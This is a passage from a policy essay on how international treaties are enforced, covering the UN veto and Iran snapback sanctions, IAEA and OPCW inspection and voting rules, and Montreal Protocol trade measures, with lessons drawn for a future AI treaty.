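Abolishing or narrowing the veto would require amending the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly would have to approve the amendment, and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, would have to ratify it. Reformers have therefore mostly asked for voluntary restraint. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that the permanent members not use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the proposal. A similar code of conduct, open to all UN members, has 130 supporters. France and Britain back the code, but neither has cast a veto since 1989. The United States, Russia and China back neither proposal.

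Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing the situation in an emergency session. Permanent members that cast a veto don't have to explain it there, though all of them had done so up to the end of 2025. The Assembly can also take up a matter on which the Council is deadlocked and recommend that member states act, under a procedure called Uniting for Peace. Neither procedure lets the Assembly order sanctions.

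### How snapback reversed the veto

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its other participants were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The United States and its allies wanted the UN sanctions to return quickly if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to reimpose them. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) solved this with a reverse voting rule, which became known as snapback:

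1. A participant that believes another is breaking the deal takes the complaint to a joint commission. The commission, the foreign ministers and, if either side asks, an advisory board have about 35 days to settle it.
2. If the complainant is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council does not vote on whether the complaint is true.
3. A 30-day clock starts. Within that time, the Council must vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
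4. If the resolution gets nine votes and no veto, the relief continues. Otherwise, the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
5. The complainant can stop the process by telling the Council that the issue is resolved. The Council can also decide otherwise, but a permanent member can veto that decision.

Suppose Britain were the only one of the Council's 15 members that wanted the sanctions back. Under the ordinary rule, it would need eight more votes and no veto. Under snapback, it could restore the sanctions by complaining and then vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. Germany could also complain, but it has no veto, so the sanctions would return only if a permanent member vetoed the resolution or the resolution got fewer than nine votes.

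John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned that others could use this precedent to get around the American veto. Sievers and Daws (2015) replied in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* that any permanent member could have vetoed Resolution 2231 itself and could veto any future resolution with a similar rule. They are right about adoption, but a permanent member that had agreed to such a rule could not cancel it alone, because any of the others could veto a repeal.

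Russia and China also gave up little in 2015. Snapback could restore only the original sanctions, all of which they had voted for and which would have stayed in force without a deal. The rule was also temporary, since Resolution 2231 was to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old sanctions had already returned.

### The attempt of 2020 and the return of sanctions in 2025

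The United States left the deal in 2018. On 14 August 2020, it asked the Council to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran, and only two members voted in favour. Six days later it triggered snapback. It argued in a legal memorandum, circulated by the United Nations (2020), that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to complain, whatever it had done since. Most of the Council, including Britain, France and Germany, disagreed, and the Council's president put no resolution to a vote. Washington declared the sanctions restored that September, but almost no other government acted on this, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

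When Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, they were still in the deal and Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limits. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September. A week later, the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). Each draft got four of the nine votes it needed, so both would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed them. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

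Russia, China and Iran called the process void, and the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out their objections. They argued that the three European states had broken their own commitments under the deal and had never properly completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Russia, China and Iran also maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and ended the sanctions with it. This argument depends on the first, because the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have come back. No court has ruled on the dispute.

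### Sanctions in force with nobody monitoring them

Formally, UN members must again refuse arms sales to Iran, block trade in missile technology and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. The UN secretariat notified governments that these measures apply. The United States, Britain, France and Germany treat them as binding, while Russia and China do not recognise them. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. If so, the embargo has not stopped one of Iran's most important suppliers.

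The snapback rule covered the return of the sanctions but not the decisions needed to run them. The restored sanctions committee still has no chair, because members must agree on one. They must also agree on the experts who monitor violations, and Russia and China rejected all eight candidates proposed in April 2026, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, after the panel had legally existed for a year without any members. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that eleven Council members voted for the extension and that Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

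Russia and China have lost only where they had no veto. In March 2026, they tried to stop the Council from meeting on the subject and lost a procedural vote by 11 to 2 (UN Press, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). The United States now plans its own monitoring panel with other willing countries. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) notes that governments set up a similar group outside the UN after the North Korea panel closed. Such a group can publish evidence but cannot require states that reject the sanctions to cooperate.

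In September the nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reported that observers saw this as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto new sanctions. On 2 December Iran repeated that resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had no mandate to discuss it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

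### Sending AI violations to the Council

An AI treaty could refer violations to the Council, as the nuclear agency does, and one draft treaty against superintelligence does appeal to it. Since the United States and China could veto any penalty against themselves, referral would be useful mainly against a smaller state that no permanent member was willing to protect, such as one that had built a secret data centre. A smaller state that trained models for an American or Chinese company would probably have a protector.

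Snapback could in principle be used against the United States and China. The Council would adopt a package of sanctions when the treaty entered into force, then suspend it for each state as long as that state complied. If the United States complained about China, China could not stop the sanctions from taking effect, because the United States could veto the resolution needed to keep them suspended. China could do the same to the United States. Each government would therefore be giving its main rival the power to put it under UN sanctions without proving a violation, and it is hard to see either agreeing to this. The drafters could require inspectors to confirm a violation before a complaint triggers snapback, but the two powers would then fight over who appoints the inspectors, as members of the Council have fought over the Iran panel.

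Sanctions against either country would also depend on governments that trade heavily with it. Russia and China have ignored the UN measures against Iran, a far less important economy, and America's allies would be at least as reluctant to sanction the United States.

The rule is more plausible for violations by third countries. Washington and Beijing could agree, before either had a client to protect, that neither could shield one later. Russia, Britain and France would have to accept this too, and after the 2025 snapback, Russia and China have reason to refuse another. Resolution 2231 also included a clause that the terms of the Iran deal should set no precedent.

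If the five permanent members did agree, the Iran case suggests several changes to the text. Experts and a committee chair should take office automatically unless a stated majority objects, and their mandate should continue until the Council votes to end it. The drafters should specify whether a state that leaves the treaty can still complain, because the American attempt to restore sanctions failed on that question in 2020. They should also name an official who certifies that the dispute procedure is complete, so that the accused state's allies cannot contest this after the sanctions return.

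## Inspection treaties: nuclear and chemical weapons

Before the Security Council can punish a state for breaking a treaty, somebody has to establish that it did. Two agencies employ inspectors to do this for nuclear and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. The United States, China and Russia belong to both. Inspectors have caught several violators, but the members then have to vote on how to respond, and most cases have stalled at that stage.

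### Two classes of member

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the permanent members of the Security Council. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else, but they keep their own. The other members promise never to acquire any and must open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, which the five accept only where they volunteer for it.

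In return, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*, the others received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. That promise has no deadline, and the five still have thousands of warheads. Many governments probably cared more that their neighbours would give up the bomb too, which required no concession from the five. West Germany and Japan also had American protection.

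Only three of the five nuclear-weapon states had to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it entered into force in 1970. France and China did not join until 1992, so the treaty operated without them for 22 years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated later, cannot enter into force until all five ratify it.

The treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states is almost impossible to change. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board. The non-nuclear states had one strong source of leverage, the treaty's initial 25-year term, but they gave it up in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

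### Seats for the most advanced

The IAEA is older than the treaty and has its own members. Its Statute needed ratification by 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. This rule was less strict than the test ban's list, since any two of the five could stay out without blocking the rest. The Statute took effect in July 1957, nine months after it opened for signature.

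A 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member of each region not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms under regional quotas.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the arrangement to talks among 12 governments in 1955 and 1956. The planners wanted Board seats for the countries that would supply the agency's technology and uranium. Belgium, then a large uranium producer, argued that there would be no agency without the producers. India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new "colonial situation". Egypt said that any country claiming to be advanced should have to prove it.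 The same demand would be reasonable in an AI treaty, because governments and companies have reasons to exaggerate or hide what their systems can do.

In 1961 the Soviet Union argued for dividing the Board equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but it never made a formal proposal. Making room for China was easier. Members created a tenth designated seat through an amendment adopted in 1984, which took effect in 1990. An extra seat takes nobody's place and only slightly dilutes the other members' votes, whereas a larger IMF share for China has to come out of other members' shares. Even so, two-thirds of the members have still not accepted a 1999 amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats.

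Each governor on the IAEA Board has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Budget decisions need two-thirds of those present and voting, and most others need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count. The United States therefore has as many votes as Niger, which it would be unlikely to accept at the IMF. It can accept this at the IAEA because the Board's own penalties are mild and anything harsher goes to the Security Council.

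### From the inspectors to the Council

A state in the treaty declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the declaration against records, seals, cameras and samples. If the numbers do not match, they ask for an explanation, and they can demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. The Statute sets out what follows:

1. The inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board.
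2. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and calls on it to put things right.
3. The Board "shall report" the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote.

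The third step is compulsory but has no deadline. Governors have used that gap to delay.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency, helped by American satellite photographs, demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

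On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. China voted against. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, then quit the IAEA in 1994. Later that year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

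The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council agreed on broad sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the Board's first report.

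Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never ruled on whether North Korea validly withdrew. The chair has held North Korea's nameplate at their conferences, which avoids a debate over its status. The Security Council stated in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, but it created no automatic penalty for withdrawal.

The inspectors found the discrepancy within months of their first visits, so it is hard to blame the later failure on them. It is also hard to blame it entirely on voting rules. By 1994 the United States was considering air strikes and feared a war that could have destroyed Seoul, so it had strong reasons to bargain whatever the Council's rules were.

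### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared plant to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few percent for reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board formally found Iran in violation in September 2005, more than two years after the agency's director general had reported Iran's secret work. The Board did not set a date for telling the Security Council.

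On 4 February 2006, the IAEA Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Kerr, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, explains how Russia and China came to vote in favour after abstaining in September. The Americans and Europeans had backed Russian diplomacy for months, including a plan for Iran to enrich its uranium at a plant in Russia. They also agreed that the Council would wait until after the Board's March meeting before acting. India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also voted for the referral, according to the country list in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

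Iran retaliated against the inspectors. It stopped observing the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that it had signed but not ratified, and made the agency remove cameras and seals that Iran's basic agreement did not require. Within a week it had started feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge. The Council did impose sanctions that December, and tightened them until 2010, because Russia and China did not veto the resolutions. Iran kept enriching uranium, even though the system worked closer to the way its designers intended than in any other case here.

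### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, whose snapback rule restored them in 2025. Meanwhile, the IAEA spent years asking about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. In May 2025 it concluded that three of these sites had held undeclared material or activities and were part of an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), 11 abstained and two did not vote (UN Geneva, 2025). Because abstentions did not count, four votes in favour would have been enough to carry the resolution. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), postponed a decision on the "timing and content" of the report to the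 Security Council.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The vote probably did not cause the attack, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered the preparations the previous November. But the finding was meant to start a diplomatic process, and instead the United States and Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, used military force on their own authority.

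The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants and ended inspections there. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but has not been able to check. In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution demanding information on the stockpile, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining uranium, as Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reported.

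The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution listed each postponement and explained that the delays were meant to give Iran more time to change course. They conceded that the delays had achieved nothing. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

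Support in the Board has recovered a little from its low point but is still well below its 2006 level. The table also includes two earlier resolutions, one from June 2020, counted by the IAEA, and one from June 2024, reported in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Kerr |
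| June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 | Called for cooperation | IAEA |
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Censured Iran | The Iran Primer |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance | UN Geneva |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information on uranium | Arms Control Today |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Ordered a declaration of uranium stocks | Dawn |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Murphy |

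In September 2026, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the agency suggested that they return in "incremental steps". Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

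Iran may also leave the treaty. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice, without the others' agreement, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Iranian lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill during the 2026 war and were pushing for one again in September, after the referral, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, argued that membership had neither protected Iran from attack nor benefited it, but said the policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Western governments have little left to threaten Iran with if it leaves, since UN sanctions are formally back in force and its plants have already been bombed.

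An AI treaty could remove some of the delay by requiring the head of the inspectorate to report directly to every member, and to the Security Council, within a fixed number of days. The members would then vote only on the response. That would have saved 15 months in Iran's case, but it wouldn't have changed any votes in the Council.

### The states that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel does not confirm that it has them. South Sudan, the only other UN member never to have joined, has no nuclear programme.

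After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control their sales. From 1992 the group generally refused to supply states that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military ones closed. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The United States had reasons of its own to end the restriction on India, which was a large market and a possible counterweight to China.

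India also holds one of the IAEA Board seats reserved for the most advanced members, so it helps to judge whether other states comply with a treaty it rejects. This arrangement has kept an important nuclear power inside the inspection agency, and an AI inspectorate could likewise admit states that refused the limits on training.

The treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, export controls and the cost of a weapons programme also helped keep the number down, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the treaty's.

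### How a deadline brought in the United States

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a single class of member, and all members must destroy their chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which had declared about 28,000 and 40,000 tonnes. The treaty was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had ratified by then.

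The United States had not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention when Hungary's ratification set the date for it to take effect. President Clinton had sent the convention to the Senate in 1993, but in September 1996 his administration called off a vote that it expected to lose. Once the convention had a start date, further delay would put the United States at a disadvantage. Members would elect the first council in May 1997, and a country outside the convention could neither take a seat nor supply inspectors. Members also had to restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members, some at once and more after three years. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales, and it lobbied for ratification.

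The convention required little that the United States was not already doing, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the convention, let it go to the floor as part of a deal to reorganise the State Department. The administration also accepted 28 conditions. On 24 April the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect. China ratified on the same day as the United States, and Russia followed in November.

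The deadline did not win over Helms, and the side deals may have mattered as much as the deadline. Still, the Law of the Sea treaty had no such deadline and has waited in the Senate since 1994. The test ban treaty couldn't have one because it cannot take effect without the United States. An AI treaty that any 40 or 50 states could bring into force, with early seats and chip trade for members only, would put similar pressure on Washington and Beijing. But its first members would be limiting themselves while the United States and China were still free to race, a risk the chemical treaty did not carry.

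The Senate's conditions also weakened the inspections. American law bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, though the convention provides for neither.

### An inspection that takes 31 votes to stop

The full membership of the OPCW elects the 41 members of its Executive Council by region for two-year terms. Sixteen of the seats go, "as a rule", to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Each member has one vote. Decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of *all* members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

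Under that rule, a resolution would need 24 votes on the IAEA's 35-member Board. The Board would still have reported Iran in 2006, with 27 votes, but none of its resolutions on Iran since 2024 would have passed. The September 2026 referral would have failed by one vote.

For one decision the convention turns the burden round. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right of refusal. The process moves within days:

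1. The requesting state sends its demand to the Council and the director-general, naming the site and the suspected violation.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
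4. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and let them in within 108 hours. It may cover up equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons, under rules known as managed access.

Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote against it. If both the accuser and the accused sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, so nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by not voting against it. The test ban's council would have 51 members, and 30 of them would have to vote for an inspection. An accused state would therefore need 22 reliable allies to block an inspection under the test ban, compared with 31 under the chemical convention.

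No state has demanded a challenge inspection in more than 29 years, even though the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran, among others, of breaking the convention. When Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent but not to search Russian laboratories.

The accusing state takes most of the risk. It has to name a particular site, which may reveal how its spies found it, and the suspect has several days to clean up. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return, and few governments want foreign inspectors in their defence laboratories. Private questions and routine inspections of declared sites carry none of these risks. Each year without a request probably also makes the first one look more hostile. Defenders of the rule reply that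 the threat alone may deter cheating. That is possible but impossible to measure, and the threat evidently did not deter Syria.

The same fears would be at least as strong for AI, since a data centre holds a company's most valuable secrets alongside the evidence inspectors need. Drafters could copy the 31-vote rule but let the head of the inspectorate start an inspection. No government would then have to make the accusation, and holding a regular number of inspections each year would make each one less insulting. The United States kept the right to refuse chemical inspections and would very likely ask for the same exemption.

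### Syria and the vote to name the culprit

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to destroy them. Syrian forces went on using sarin and chlorine. The OPCW's inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but their mandate did not let them say who. A joint team with the UN identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

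Britain then called a special session of all OPCW members, where Russia had no veto. On 27 June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation attribute attacks, passing the two-thirds threshold of 71 votes. Russia objected that this amounted to amending the convention, which a single vote against can block. The majority treated it as a use of existing powers. The team set up to attribute attacks blamed the Syrian air force for several of them. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

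AP (2026) reported that no member had lost its vote before Syria. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* called the penalty largely symbolic, which seems right. Bashar al-Assad's government neither admitted the attacks nor declared the rest of its programme, which the OPCW believes covered about 100 more sites. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

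Syria's vote may have been more useful as a reward than as a punishment. The new government wanted to end the country's isolation, and regaining the vote was a visible reward for cooperating. It also wanted relief from far harsher American measures, and Washington announced the day before that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### Who punishes

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
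| Ratifications needed to start | 18, at least three from a list of five states | Any 65 |
| Governing council | 35 seats, about 13 for the most advanced in nuclear technology | 41 seats, 16 normally for the largest chemical industries |
| Votes for a finding against a state | More than half of those voting | Two-thirds of all council members |
| Inspection of a suspected site | The agency asks, and the Board can press the state to agree | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it |
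| Strongest penalty of its own | Suspension by two-thirds of members voting | Suspension by two-thirds of members voting |
| Notice needed to leave | Three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 90 days |

The strict default for chemical weapons inspections has never led to a challenge inspection, while the IAEA's much weaker power to ask for access produced the evidence against North Korea. The IAEA had a permanent staff who routinely visited declared sites and noticed when the numbers were wrong. An AI inspectorate would probably learn more from regular visits to known data centres than from a right to search secret ones, though it would need that right to catch a state that declared nothing.

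Beyond suspending a member's rights, both agencies can only refer a case to the United Nations. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006 and on North Korea after its first nuclear test, when all five permanent members agreed. It imposed none on Syria for its chemical attacks, because Russia and China vetoed them in February 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that April and struck Syria again with Britain and France a year later, both times without the Council's approval. None of these sanctions or strikes targeted a great power.

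In November 2023 Russia ran for another term on the OPCW's Executive Council and lost, after Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the seats open to Eastern Europe. The Chemical Weapons Convention says that one of the region's seats should "as a rule" go to the country with the most significant chemical industry, which is Russia, but this did not guarantee its re-election. Russia remained a member of the OPCW with an ordinary vote in the full conference. The IAEA's designated seats are safer, because the outgoing Board fills them and has never dropped one of the five nuclear powers. American and Chinese negotiators of an AI treaty would doubtless ask for seats like the IAEA's.

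## Trade measures as enforcement: the ozone treaty and the World Trade Organization

Trade measures don't require the Security Council, which the nuclear and chemical inspectorates depend on to punish serious violations. Any government can refuse to trade with a state, and a treaty can oblige all its members to do so together. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade measures to get states to join. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used them to make members obey rulings, including the United States in one important case.

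### What the Montreal Protocol required

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states and regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It did so on 1 January 1989. No country consumed as much as a third, so none could block the treaty alone, but the threshold would have been very hard to reach without the United States, the largest consumer. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0.

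Members also had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. The original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave them a year from entry into force to end imports of these chemicals from non-members. The version now in force, also published by UNEP, bans exports to non-members too, and provides for bans on imported products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member may still trade if it can show that it meets the limits. A member that refuses to accept the limits on a later group of chemicals counts as a non-member for that group.

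The drafters had also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The economist Scott Barrett reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that experts judged this impractical because importers could not tell from a product how it was made.

### Stricter limits without new ratifications

The first limits were modest. Members had to freeze consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth and later by half. The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set a reverse voting rule for the last cut. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the members voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

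Members can also adopt an adjustment, which tightens the limits on a chemical that the protocol already controls. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, they must seek consensus and vote only as a last resort. The vote needs two-thirds of the members voting, including, since 1990, a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment does not need ratification, and it binds every member about six months after official notice, including those that voted against it.

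An amendment, which can add new chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it. The amendment that members agreed on in London in June 1990 took more than two years to enter into force, while the adjustments they agreed on in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all members within ten months. By 1998 members had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times.

The United States has no veto over adjustments. It would need around two dozen other developed countries, or a third of all members, to block one. It accepted this rule for a treaty whose direction it favoured, and members have always decided by consensus, so nobody knows how the United States would react to losing a vote. A member that objected could leave on a year's notice, but it would then face the trade ban.

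An AI treaty could use the same division. Governments would ratify an initial limit on training compute and a procedure for changing it, and later changes to the limit would bind them without another vote in the U.S. Senate. Senators would probably anticipate this, since opponents of the Law of the Sea treaty complained about such a power.

### Paying developing countries to join

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to use many more. India was planning to expand production and at first refused to join, and China stayed out too. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits, but they also wanted money.

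In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. Developed countries finance it based on the scale for UN contributions, and they had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

A committee of 14 runs the fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. When all 14 vote, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of one group can block a decision. The IMF's rules would have given contributors control of the money, while one vote per country in a full meeting would have given it to recipients. Both sides could accept the double majority because it let donors protect their contributions and recipients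 stop the fund from imposing terms on them.

### Barrett's tipping point

Economists call a treaty self-enforcing if states gain more by belonging to it than by staying out. Such a treaty is difficult to design for the ozone layer, because a country that keeps using CFCs still benefits when everyone else stops. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way, but what counts as small varies by problem, from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

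A ban on trade between members and non-members gives outsiders more reason to join as membership grows. When few countries have joined, an outsider can still trade with nearly everyone, and joining would cut it off from most of its partners. Once most countries have joined, it loses most of its partners by staying out. There is a tipping point between these two cases, after which every remaining country does better by joining.

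Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use an example with five identical countries. A country that makes no effort to protect the environment keeps 5 points. Each country that does make the effort gives up those 5 points but produces 2 points for every country, itself included. Free trade with a partner is worth 3 points. Without any link between the two issues, all five countries trade freely and each gains 3 points by making no effort, whatever the others do. Now suppose that members trade freely only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders:

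| Other countries that have joined | Points from joining | Points from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

If three other countries have joined, a country that joins gets 2 points from each of the four contributors and 3 from each of its three trading partners, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it saves 5 points, gets 6 from the others' efforts and 3 from trade with the one other outsider, for a total of 14. The tipping point is therefore three other members. Each country has 22 points if all five join and 17 if none do, but no country wants to join first.

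Requiring three ratifications before the treaty takes effect solves that problem, because the treaty binds no country until the other two would gain by joining.

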